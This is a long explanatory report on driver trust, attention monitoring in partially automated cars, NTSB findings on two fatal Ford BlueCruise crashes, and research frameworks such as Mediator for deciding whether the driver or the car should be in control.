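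Drivers can learn from experience that a system does less than its name suggests. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with 103 Tesla users who had used standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Their reasons for switching the systems off, or for the systems switching themselves off, included missing lane markings and behaviour as serious as steering into oncoming traffic. Drivers who have seen that are unlikely to take "Full Self-Driving" literally. A new owner or someone borrowing the car lacks that experience, and should not have to get it from a dangerous mistake.

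### Showing drivers what the car has detected

When a driver sees a pedestrian step towards the kerb but can't tell whether the car has detected them, the driver has to choose between waiting and taking over. Waiting is dangerous if the car hasn't detected the pedestrian, but taking over when it has is unnecessary and may interrupt a manoeuvre that was going well.

*With a Little Help From My Car* (Human Factors, February 2026) tested whether sharing the vehicle's situation awareness with drivers changes how they take over in complex urban environments. Sharing this information reduced how often drivers chose to switch off the automation, and it did not delay their responses when they had to take over. The second result matters because reassured drivers might relax and respond late.

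Other research helps explain the first result. In *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, 76 per cent of respondents reported switching the system off when they did not trust it. Participants in UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* were comfortable leaving easy driving to the system but preferred to step in when conditions were complex or uncertain. They trusted the system less when it behaved ambiguously. A busy street has many ambiguous moments, and a display can clarify some of them.

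Fewer disengagements are an improvement only if the avoided ones were unnecessary. The count would also fall if a display persuaded a driver to leave the automation on just before it made a mistake. Response time is also a limited measure, since a driver can take the wheel promptly and then steer into the wrong lane. The finding is good evidence against one danger, but it doesn't show what happens when the car's view of the street is wrong.

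*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with 48 drivers in a simulator of a level 2 car that failed silently, meaning it missed a hazard and gave no warning. One group had no extra display. A second saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, projected onto the view ahead. A third saw a green line showing the car's planned path over the next three to five seconds, and a fourth saw both. Each driver met six hazards, including a pedestrian coming out from behind a parked vehicle, and drove either by day or by night.

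When the system failed, the display might show a pedestrian with no box, or the green line running straight through them. Either could alert a driver who was looking, though a missing box is harder to notice than a flashing light. Drivers' awareness improved most when the display showed what the car had detected, and their trust rose most when it showed the car's planned path. In the statistical models, the displays appeared to improve takeovers by raising drivers' awareness.

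These results support showing drivers what the car has missed as well as what it plans, but they are tentative. The study had eight combinations of display and lighting, with an average of only six drivers in each. The participants were between 23 and 42, were already familiar with driver assistance, and rated their own awareness. The gain in trust is also hard to interpret because the system being tested was failing. The gain could be reasonable if it came from drivers being able to see the car's mistakes, but it would be harmful if the green line just made the car look competent.

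Displays draw drivers' attention from the road. *The Effect of Augmented Reality Cues on Glance Behavior and Driver-Initiated Takeover* found that highlighting pedestrians and vehicles at junctions is a promising way to improve awareness and trust, but the study had only eight participants. The attention a display takes probably depends on what it shows. An earlier comparison summarised in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) found that showing the car's own planned path increased trust, whereas adding the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. The car's own path is a single line that is quick to read, but a crowded street may add a dozen more paths.

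### Vibration cues for drivers who are doing something else

A display can't help someone who is looking at a phone. In *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis at Rice University, Pandey (2021) tried sending information through the skin instead, on the theory that touch would interfere less with a task that occupies the eyes and ears. The cues were meant to keep people informed without interrupting them, not to ask them to take over.

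Pandey first tested seven vibration patterns on 14 students and kept the five they recognised best. Each pattern stood for one event on the road ahead: an accident, a traffic jam, road construction, an animal or a closure. For the main experiment, Pandey recruited 136 students with driving licences and analysed the results of 134. The students played the phone game Fruit Ninja while a screen showed a recorded drive that represented a level 4 car. Half wore an armband with two small vibrating motors and had spent 15 minutes learning the patterns and being tested on them. The others had ten minutes to memorise the list of events.

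| Measure | With vibration cues | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Events identified, out of five (mean) | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| Looks up at the road (mean) | 36 | 134 |
| Looks up at the road (median) | 20 | 140 |
| Fruit Ninja games played (mean) | 9.40 | 9.36 |

The vibration cues helped people identify more events, with no sign that they interfered with the game, and participants did not find them disruptive. Answers about road construction were worse than those about the other events, and some people confused its pattern with the one for an animal on the road. A vibration code therefore depends on patterns that people can tell apart without effort.

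The fall in how often drivers looked up at the road is harder to judge. Over 16 minutes of driving, it went from 134 looks, or about one every 7 seconds, to 36, or about one every 26 seconds. In a level 4 car that never needs the driver, looking up less often is simply convenient. In a level 3 car, a driver who recognises the buzz for a traffic jam knows that traffic is slowing but not that a motorcycle is alongside. The cues may therefore make drivers more aware of what is coming but less aware of what is nearby.

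Pandey could not test takeovers because the drive was recorded, so the experiment can't show which effect would matter more. The participants were all students aged 18 to 24, and the cues always matched the event ahead. If the car missed an accident and the armband stayed still, a driver who had come to rely on the cues might be worse off than a driver without them.

### Trust that matches the system's ability

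Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Kim explains that drivers who trust a system too much may misuse it, while those who trust it too little may stop using it and lose its benefits. Calibration applies to particular conditions as well as to the system as a whole. If a car handles motorway curves well but often makes errors at roundabouts, a driver with calibrated trust relaxes a little on the curves and gets ready to steer before each roundabout.

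Many experiments measure whether a design increases trust, not whether drivers trust the system the right amount. In Kim's simulator experiments, information about the automation made drivers trust and accept it more, and announcing manoeuvres by sound worked especially well. That helps drivers who were too wary, but it could make things worse for those who already trusted the system too much. A better test would include roads the system handles badly and check whether trust falls there.

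Well-calibrated trust may not be enough to keep a level 2 driver watching. If a system makes a serious mistake once in 20,000 kilometres, a driver who trusts it to handle the next kilometre is almost certainly right. But *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that higher trust went with less attention to monitoring, so better information about the system's reliability could encourage drivers to stop looking. It would be more useful to show them when the odds of a mistake have changed, for instance because the lane markings ahead are faint.

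Drivers are unreliable judges of how well they are following the road. Tesla users interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reported greater awareness with Autopilot than when driving manually, because they had more time to look around. According to the paper, however, over-reliance and tiredness may reduce drivers' actual awareness even when they report an increase. In a Macquarie University study described in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025), drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, yet they recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving actively.

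This weakens the case for any display supported mainly by drivers' reports that they felt better informed. Pandey's method of stopping the drive and asking drivers what lay ahead is a better test, because confidence alone is less likely to produce correct answers. Measuring how soon drivers react to a hazard the car has missed would be better still.

### What the car can find out about the driver

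MIT CTL's *Human-aware automation* (2026) argues that the biggest challenges ahead in driving automation are more about understanding the driver than sensing the road. For example, a small turn of the wheel may mean that the driver wants to avoid a pothole, has begun to change lanes or has shifted in the seat. The indicator settles some of these cases, and the navigation route settles others if the driver has entered one. If the system misinterprets the turn, it may resist a deliberate movement or give up control after an accidental one.

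It is harder to detect what the driver has noticed. Gaze tracking can estimate where someone is looking, but not whether they have taken in what is there. A spoken assistant like the one Clark designed could ask what is in the next lane, and a correct answer would be stronger evidence than a glance. This exchange would take several seconds, so the method suits a planned handover before a motorway exit much better than an emergency.

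Leaving the automation on doesn't show that a driver is fit to take over. In the survey in which 76 per cent switched partial automation off when they did not trust it, only 22 per cent did so when they noticed they were getting sleepy. Switching it off might not have helped, since a sleepy person steering by hand could easily drift out of the lane. Such a driver needs to stop and rest, but a car that can't detect sleepiness has no basis for suggesting a stop.

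## How a car checks that its driver is paying attention

A driver monitoring system estimates whether the driver is paying attention and warns them if they don't seem to be. The system can measure only outward signs, such as force on the steering wheel or the direction of the eyes, so it needs a rule for deciding when those signs indicate inattention. If the rule is too lenient, a driver can look away for most of a minute without a warning.

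### From the camera to the brakes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E monitors its driver. The car's partial automation, BlueCruise, has a hands-free mode for mapped motorways and a hands-required mode for other roads. Suppose a driver in hands-free mode looks down at the navigation screen and keeps looking at it.

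1. A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face, and software estimates the direction of the gaze from the eyes and head.
2. The software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument display, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
3. A timer starts when the gaze leaves the windscreen.
4. After five seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. At 70 mph it has travelled more than 150 metres by then. A driver who is looking at the instrument display gets only the visual warning at first, and the chime follows three seconds later.
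5. If the driver still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning that the driver can feel.
6. Finally, the car brakes. It slows to 10 km/h if it can detect the lane lines and there is no vehicle in front, or stops completely if it can't detect the lines.

Some other cars, including the Teslas in the four-week trial, also use a lockout. Slowing the car reduces the immediate danger, and a lockout gives the driver a reason to heed the warnings next time.

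Errors can occur well before the alerts begin. The Ford camera's estimate of gaze could be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 6.6 centimetres at the bottom of the windscreen, so the system might count a look at the top of the dashboard as a look at the road. The zones are also crude, so the timer runs even when a driver is checking the next lane through a side window, just as it would if they were reading the screen.

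### Steering-wheel sensors and cameras

Like those Teslas, many cars have relied on a steering-wheel sensor that detects turning force, or torque. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, a visual warning appears after 15 seconds without steering input.

Torque on the steering wheel is poor evidence of attention. A driver can nudge the wheel while reading a phone, or hang a weight on it. The sensor can also miss an attentive driver whose hand rests lightly on the wheel. Before a Tesla hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected torque for 25 seconds, about 1 per cent of that time. During the rest, the sensor provided no information about where the driver was looking. The NTSB later urged six manufacturers that relied on torque alone to develop a better method.

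A camera measures something closer to attention, and it still works when the driver's hands are off the wheel. The Mach-E used both methods in hands-required mode and the camera alone in hands-free mode. But Ford designed the camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. The car's separate drowsiness feature relies on variation in the driver's steering, so it works only while the driver is steering by hand, not while BlueCruise steers.

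### Why a look at the road is not enough

Someone can look at the road and fail to notice what is on it, especially if they don't expect anything. In laboratory work that the NTSB reviewed, Wolfe and colleagues found that people could recognise a road hazard from less than half a second of video when half of the clips contained one. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe put hazards in only 1 per cent of clips, people who saw the footage briefly missed 57 per cent of the hazards. A car stopped in a moving lane late at night is much more like the rare hazards in the second study.

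Victor and colleagues found that drivers could have their eyes on a threat and their hands on the wheel and still not act, because they expected the automation to respond. Those drivers would pass both a steering-torque check and a camera check. Monitoring is therefore much better at catching drivers who aren't looking than those who are daydreaming or trust the car too much.

### The San Antonio crash

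At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was driving in hands-free mode on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, while its 44-year-old driver followed directions to a charging station. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane, and another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered away.

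The road was straight and lit, with a clear line of sight for about 12 seconds at that speed. The car had warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it, when the Honda was some 270 metres ahead. He must have looked up after the second warning, but not for long. His gaze in the last five seconds went as follows:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
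| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He looked at the road three times in the five seconds, for a total of one second. (Another passage in the same report gives a total of no more than 0.4 seconds, which doesn't match the individual glances it lists.) He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The monitoring software nevertheless rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and issued no further alert.

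The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems slightly too high, because each alert came after he had looked away for at least five seconds, and most of the glance that triggered the earlier alert happened more than 30 seconds before the crash. The total fits a period of 34 to 37 seconds better. Over either period, he looked away about half the time, on a motorway at night.

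The car itself offered little protection in this situation, so safety depended almost entirely on the driver's attention. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving. Signs and bridges can look like stopped vehicles to the sensors, and braking hard for a bridge is also dangerous. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on but did not activate. Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to recognise a stationary vehicle confidently enough at that speed in the dark.

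Police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment. Investigators could not establish why he had stopped, but thought his impairment could have contributed.

### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a Toyota Prius was stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. According to the police, it had broken down, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E in hands-free mode hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, in a work zone with a limit of 45 mph, and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing on the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car. As in San Antonio, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the crash.

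In this crash, the monitoring software recorded the 23-year-old driver as looking through the windscreen for all of the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. The only picture the camera saved, taken two seconds before the crash, shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel with her thumb around it.

The NTSB thought the object was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but investigators could not access the phone to check whether she had been using an app.

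In November 2024, they tested whether the car would have noticed. They put a driver in the same posture in a stationary Mach-E and watched the software's output as he looked at various points. When he looked at a phone held on top of the wheel, either upright or sideways, the software recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, it correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments. The camera pointed at his face, so it could not show what was between his eyes and the road.

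The test is good evidence that a driver could use a phone in that position without triggering an alert, but weaker evidence about what happened in the crash, because it involved only one man, who was three inches taller than the woman he stood in for. The NTSB also estimated that her blood alcohol level at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test found the active ingredient of cannabis. A driver in that condition might have missed the stopped cars even without a phone.

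Her speed made the task harder than it would have been for any driver going slower. At 71 mph, the road layout let her see the Elantra for about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at 45 mph. Another car swerving out of the lane ahead may have shortened that time. Ford's optional speed-limit feature for cruise control was evidently off, because she was going more than 20 mph over the limit, which is the most it allows.

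### The findings on Ford's design, and Ford's reply

NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to distraction and overreliance on the automation, with alcohol as a further cause in Philadelphia. It also criticised the design, in which brief glances at the road could reset the distraction timer and the camera could not distinguish a driver looking at a phone from one looking at the road behind it. Drivers could switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise was running, set a cruising speed well above the limit, and use hands-free mode in a work zone.

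BlueCruise had these faults even though Ford restricted hands-free driving to mapped roads and tracked the driver's gaze, safeguards that investigators had for years been urging other manufacturers to adopt. IIHS and Consumer Reports had also rated the system favourably against its competitors.

NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make its new cars warn drivers about short distractions that add up, distinguish a look at the road from a look at something in front of it, and time alerts so that drivers don't look away from the road for long. It also asked Ford to require emergency braking to be on and to tighten the speed settings. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to require the same kind of monitoring in all new level 2 cars, and to make the cars record driver alerts and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. The letters to Ford,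 NHTSA and the Department of Transportation, dated 14 April, requested a reply within 90 days.

Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". According to ArcaMax, Ford spokesperson Amy Mast added that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents". The Ford driver in Philadelphia was impaired, but in San Antonio the drunk driver was the one the Ford hit. Shepardson reported a narrower version of the statement, in which Ford noted that one of the two Mach-E drivers was impaired. The absence of equipment failures is also a weak defence, because the monitoring worked as Ford had designed it and the investigators objected to the design.

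The board concluded that the crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise, according to CBT News. NHTSA had three investigations of the system pending at the time.

Drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by autumn 2026, Dnistran reported in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that a second generation will handle motorway interchanges and merges, but the driver will still have to supervise it.

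Ford had reported three fatal crashes involving its level 2 systems to NHTSA by the end of 2025. It would be unfair to compare that count with the roughly ten deaths that American roads as a whole would see over the same billion miles, because hands-free driving takes place on motorways, which are safer than other roads, and the count may be incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators.

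### How brief glances reset the clock

Ford's timer measured each continuous look away from the road and reset to zero whenever the camera detected a look back, even a single observation of 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore read the central screen for 4.7 seconds, look up for 0.3 seconds and repeat this for half a minute without a warning, because the timer would never reach five seconds. At 75 mph, the driver would cover a kilometre in that time and watch the road for about 60 metres of it.

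Another rule adds up the glances. It triggers an alert once the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and resets the total only after the driver has looked ahead for two seconds without a break. These thresholds come from Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme. The glance patterns in the table are invented, except the third, which repeats the San Antonio driver's last five seconds over and over.

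| Glance pattern, repeated | Time looking away in 30 seconds | Five-second timer | Adding-up rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen 4.7 s, road 0.3 s | 28.2 s | No alert | Alert after 10.6 s |
| Screen 2.5 s, road 0.5 s | 25 s | No alert | Alert after 11.5 s |
| San Antonio pattern | 24 s | No alert | Alert after 12.4 s |
| Side window 1.5 s, road 1 s, while merging | 18 s | No alert | Alert after 16 s |
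| Mirror 1 s, road 4 s | 6 s | No alert | No alert |

The adding-up rule flags all three distracted drivers but not the one making ordinary mirror checks. It also gives a false alarm for the merging driver if the software counts a glance out of a side window as looking away, as Ford's did. A designer could avoid some of these alarms by treating side glances differently when the indicator is on.

Nobody can tell whether such a rule would have saved the Honda's driver, because the detailed record covers only five seconds, and the Ford's driver may have looked ahead long enough before that to clear the total. He also had an alert eight seconds before the crash, and it didn't help him. His response to it suggests that the reset matters at least as much as the threshold. An alert that continued until he had watched the road for two seconds would have given him a far better chance of realising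 that the Honda wasn't moving.

### What the rules and ratings require

European law has required a distraction warning in new car models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The system must monitor the driver's gaze and warn of distraction during both manual driving and partial automation.

Euro NCAP's criteria are voluntary, but a car needs eye-tracking to get a top rating. Besides the adding-up rule, the criteria call for an alert when the driver looks away for more than three seconds at a time, compared with five in the Mach-E. The system must also detect phone use, including when the driver holds the phone at the top of the steering wheel, as the Philadelphia driver appears to have done.

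IIHS has published its own tests for partial automation since March 2024. Testers check how accurately the car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat the monitoring. The tests have no legal force, but a poor public rating gives a manufacturer some reason to improve.

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. NTSB asked for one in 2020, and NHTSA presented early results from its research in November 2025. NHTSA also missed a November 2024 deadline, set by Congress, to issue a rule requiring new cars to have technology that prevents drunk and impaired driving. It planned to spend until November 2026 analysing comments on a preliminary notice.

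Better automatic braking would make lapses of attention less deadly. From September 2029, most new American cars must be able to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least start braking for one at up to 90 mph. The NTSB estimated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it had just enough room to stop from 62 mph. By one study's figures, reducing the impact speed from 74 to 39 mph would cut the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76 per cent to under 1 per cent.

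### Tesla's 2023 recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there. NHTSA had spent more than two years investigating crashes involving Autopilot and was concerned that the car's checks on the driver might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla responded with a software update that made the visual warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers switched on the automatic steering or used it away from motorways. The update also suspended drivers from using the automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

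When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with automation that people could use very freely. At the same time, it opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, because updated cars had been in further crashes and the agency's own early tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

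More prominent warnings are also unlikely to do much about drivers who silence the car's alerts by nudging the wheel, as drivers in Mueller and colleagues' trial learned to do.

### Measuring readiness to take over

Some researchers want to go beyond tracking gaze and measure whether the driver could take control well if necessary. Possible signs include heart rate, sweating and brain activity, which may change even when a driver's outward behaviour doesn't.

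Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, tested several of these signs together in a driving simulator. Each participant took over driving in two kinds of situation, one with a moving pedestrian and one with a crash blocking the road. They did this with no other task, while having a conversation, and while holding information in memory. The researchers recorded how the car moved, how demanding the drivers found the task, their skin conductance and heart rate variability, and activity in the front of the brain, measured with near-infrared light.

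The type of hazard affected the takeovers most. Drivers responded faster and more steadily to the crash, while their manoeuvres around the pedestrian were longer and more variable. The extra tasks affected their control of the car less, and the bodily signals varied less consistently with the tasks. A score based on the driver alone would therefore miss a large part of what determines the outcome. The same driver may be ready for a blocked lane but not for a child near the kerb, so a useful system would have to combine data from the cabin camera and the outside sensors.

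The study doesn't show that distraction is harmless, because conversation and memory tasks leave the eyes free, unlike the navigation screen in San Antonio. A longer manoeuvre isn't necessarily worse, since the driver may have to wait for a moving pedestrian. Most of these signals would also be hard to collect in a car, because few drivers will wear a brain sensor on their commute. For now, gaze is the more practical measure, though it reveals less about the driver's state of mind.

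### False alarms, privacy and resentment

Stricter monitoring will produce more false alarms. Even the Teslas in the four-week trial often warned drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers who get many false warnings may start to treat the chime as a nuisance to switch off. Still, a mistaken chime does far less harm than mistaken braking. Ford had a serious reason to stop its cruise control from braking for every bridge at 75 mph, but that reason doesn't apply to warning a driver to look up.

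The privacy problem depends on what happens to the data. A car can analyse the driver's face and sound a warning without storing or sending anything. The Mach-E's monitoring module saved only a few seconds of gaze data and one photograph, and only after a trigger such as a crash. But some cars also sent Ford a record of when the driver's eyes left the road and how fast the car was going. Drivers had to agree to share data before first using BlueCruise, although they could later withdraw consent and keep the feature.

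Deleting everything would also make crashes harder to investigate. Without the photograph from Philadelphia, investigators would have had a high-confidence reading that the driver was watching the road, and no reason to test what the camera could miss. A short recording that the car keeps only after a crash preserves most of the benefit to investigators, and is much easier to justify than sending a manufacturer data about ordinary journeys.

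Drivers who resent the warnings may look for ways to defeat them, which is why IIHS tests with weights and why a sensor that is easy to fool is a poor choice. Others will stop using the automation. An IIHS comparison of older Nissan and BMW models, which NTSB cites, found no lower crash rate in cars with partial automation than in similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. So a driver who gives up lane centring because of the chimes, but leaves emergency braking on, probably loses some comfort and very little safety. Europe's warnings, however, also sound during manual driving. A driver there can't escape a badly tuned system by taking the wheel, so manufacturers have more reason to reduce false alarms.

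## Deciding who should drive as abilities change

Before a car prompts its driver to take over, its software must determine whether control should change hands. The simplest method is a fixed rule, under which the system drives inside its operating domain and hands control back at the edge. Drivers can learn such a rule and engineers can test it, but it ignores the driver's condition. It returns control in the same way whether the driver is wide awake or nearly asleep. It also leaves a driver who is texting in control, even if the car could drive that stretch well.

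Adaptive automation instead adjusts how much the system does as conditions change. One version estimates how well the driver and the system could each drive now and over the next few minutes, then gives control to whichever would drive better. This requires much more information, and an error in either estimate can put the wrong one in control. In the Philadelphia crash, the monitoring software rated an impaired driver as attentive with high confidence. An adaptive rule that relied on that rating would have classified her as fit to drive.

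### The fitness plane

The European Commission co-funded the Mediator project from 2019 to 2023 to develop a system that compares driver and car in this way. Van Nes and colleagues present its central idea as a chart, the Driver/Automation Fitness Plane. The driver's fitness gets worse from left to right, and the automation's gets worse from bottom to top. Fitness means the ability to drive at that moment, so an experienced driver becomes less fit while reading a message, and a good lane-centring system becomes less fit where lane markings have worn away.

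In the lower left corner, both the driver and the automation are fit to drive. The driver can choose which of them drives, and the automation can act as a backup if the driver stays in control.

In the upper left, the automation has degraded but the driver is fit, so the driver should take control. A typical cause of the degradation is heavy rain that interferes with the sensors. A fixed rule would also hand control to the driver here, but without first checking whether the driver is fit.

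An adaptive rule adds the most in the lower-right case, where the driver has become distracted or tired and the automation is working well. The car then takes over or offers to. But the automation has to be able to handle the whole driving task. A level 2 system depends on a driver who watches the road, so it cannot take over from a driver who has stopped watching.

In the upper right corner, neither the driver nor the automation is fit to drive, and the car should come to a safe stop. Van Nes and colleagues do not consider stopping satisfactory and want designers to prevent this situation. They distinguish corrective actions, such as urging a tired driver to take a break, from preventive ones, such as giving a bored driver something to do before fatigue sets in.

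Traffic, road and weather conditions form a third axis because they determine how much fitness driving requires. A slightly tired driver may manage an empty motorway but not a junction full of cyclists.

### Three modes based on the driver's duties

Van Nes and colleagues would also replace the SAE levels, at least in what the car tells its driver, with three modes that describe what the driver has to do. In Continuous Mediation, the driver is responsible throughout, whatever assistance is on. In Driver in Stand-by, the driver can briefly do something else but must be able to resume driving within a few seconds. In Time to Sleep, the driver is free for longer, possibly several hours. The car also shows how long the current mode will last, since a driver with two minutes can answer a message but shouldn't start a film.

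In *Results of the MEDIATOR driving simulator evaluation studies*, Borowsky, Schwarz-Chassidim and colleagues say the first two modes roughly match levels 2 and 3.

More automation requires less of the driver and more of the car. *A Markov Decision Process approach to human-autonomous driving control logic* (Vermunt, 2020), a master's thesis written within the project, quantifies this using its own four levels of automation and scores from 0 to 3 for the driver and the car.

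| Automation level | Driver fitness needed | Automation fitness needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

A driver who scores 1 in a car that scores 2 can safely use only level 2. If the car's score then falls to 1, no level is safe, and the car has to rouse the driver or stop.

### One trip across the plane

Suppose a driver sets off at nine in the evening on a two-hour motorway journey in a car with all three modes. The driver is alert and the road is dry, which puts the driver in the lower left corner. The car offers to drive, but the driver prefers to steer.

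By ten past ten, the driver is blinking slowly and wandering within the lane. They have moved to the lower right, and the car again offers to take over. Stand-by would be a poor choice because it relies on a sleepy person to take back control within seconds. Time to Sleep suits the driver better, provided the car can handle the next stretch alone. The driver accepts and dozes off.

At 10.25, a weather service reports rain 30 kilometres ahead that is too heavy for the car to handle. MEDIATOR describes an automation monitor that can use the car's position to look up such reports, along with roadworks and congestion. At 110 km/h the rain is about 16 minutes away, so the car can wake the driver now. If the driver is still too tired to drive, the car can pull into a service area before the rain, as long as it can take the exit without help. If the car waited until the rain affected its sensors,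 it would need help from a sleeping driver, and both would be in the upper right corner.

Vermunt compared these two approaches in a simulation. The simpler program looked only one step ahead. The other used a Markov decision process, a method for choosing a series of actions when their results are uncertain. It looks for the actions that maximise

E[Σ γᵗRₜ],

the expected total of the rewards R at each time step t. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The rewards represent comfort, while safety is a separate constraint. Entering an unsafe state costs more than the program's whole budget, so it can't accept danger in exchange for a more comfortable ride.

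In the main test, the car's abilities declined while the driver was still unfit to take over. The simpler program made an emergency stop at step 47. By then the planner had sounded a wake-up alert and begun to reduce the automation, and it completed all 120 steps. When Vermunt made level changes liable to fail, the simpler program stopped at step 14 in every run. The planner also ended some runs early when a change might take several attempts. These results are good evidence that looking ahead helps, but Vermunt chose the number that set the simulated driver's response to the alert, and real drivers may wake slowly or not at all.

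### Adding up what driver and car lack

Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose a second formulation, named for driver, environment and vehicle, with three indexes that each run from 0 to 1. Driver involvement is the share of the driver's mental and physical resources available for driving. Environment complexity is the share of those resources a driver would need to drive safely in a given place. Vehicle engagement is the share of the driving task that the available automation can cover, with 1 reserved for a level 5 car.

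Subtracting the driver or vehicle index from 1 gives a deficit. For a given level of complexity, the two deficits combine as follows:

cumulative deficit = driver deficit + vehicle deficit − 1

A negative result means that driver and car together have more capacity than the task needs. A positive result means they have too little, and the car should act before it gets there, if necessary by stopping. The evening journey might look like this, with invented values:

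| Situation | Driver deficit | Vehicle deficit | Cumulative deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert driver, dry road | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Tired driver, dry road | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Tired driver, heavy rain | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Rested driver, heavy rain | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Rain also makes driving harder for a person, which the sum leaves out. Halin and colleagues hold complexity constant for simplicity and say that how to calculate it is an open question. Counting objects isn't enough, because a group of people chatting on the pavement may matter less than one person walking towards a crossing.

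A more basic problem is that addition treats the abilities of driver and car as interchangeable. Halin and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes perfect cooperation. Under the formula, a driver and car with deficits of 0.5 each are just sufficient together. In San Antonio, the driver watched the road about half the time, and the car steered and held its speed but would not slow for a stopped vehicle, so neither made up for what the other lacked. Vermunt's table has the same weakness, because some level is always available when the two scores total at least 3. A safer calculation would check each part of the task separately, including who would notice a stopped vehicle.

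If a car takes over more of the driving when the driver is tired, the driver may get sleepier and be harder to bring back to the task. Halin and colleagues cite researchers who would keep drivers as involved as their condition allows, whereas Mediator lets the driver choose who drives when both driver and car are fit to. If the driver will have to take over again in ten minutes, keeping them involved seems the safer default.

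### What people have tried on the road

*DEV* remains a theoretical proposal. Halin and colleagues have yet to develop reliable ways to estimate the indexes or a model that turns them into a measure of risk.

Mediator got much further, with six prototypes and over 200 participants, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 3* from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. But most of this work tested how a car should present a change of control, which is easier to study than whether the car correctly decided who should drive.

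*Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest road study, in which 50 people rode around Linköping in Sweden. They sat behind dummy controls while a professional driver in the other front seat imitated the automation. Participants tried both Mediator's display, which had countdowns, explanations and offers to take over, and a simpler display. An eye tracker detected distraction, but the participants' own sleepiness ratings triggered the fatigue warnings, and the car's position on the route triggered the planned changes in automation. The study therefore could not show whether a car can recognise a tired driver or predict its own limits.

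On the opening stretch, where participants had to supervise, those with usable data were distracted for a median of 0.67 per cent of the time with Mediator and 1.12 per cent with the simpler display. The software counted them as distracted only once they had used up a two-second allowance for looking away. The median length of each person's longest distraction was 1.0 seconds with Mediator and 1.8 seconds with the simpler display. These are useful improvements, but they come from 27 people driving for about seven minutes.

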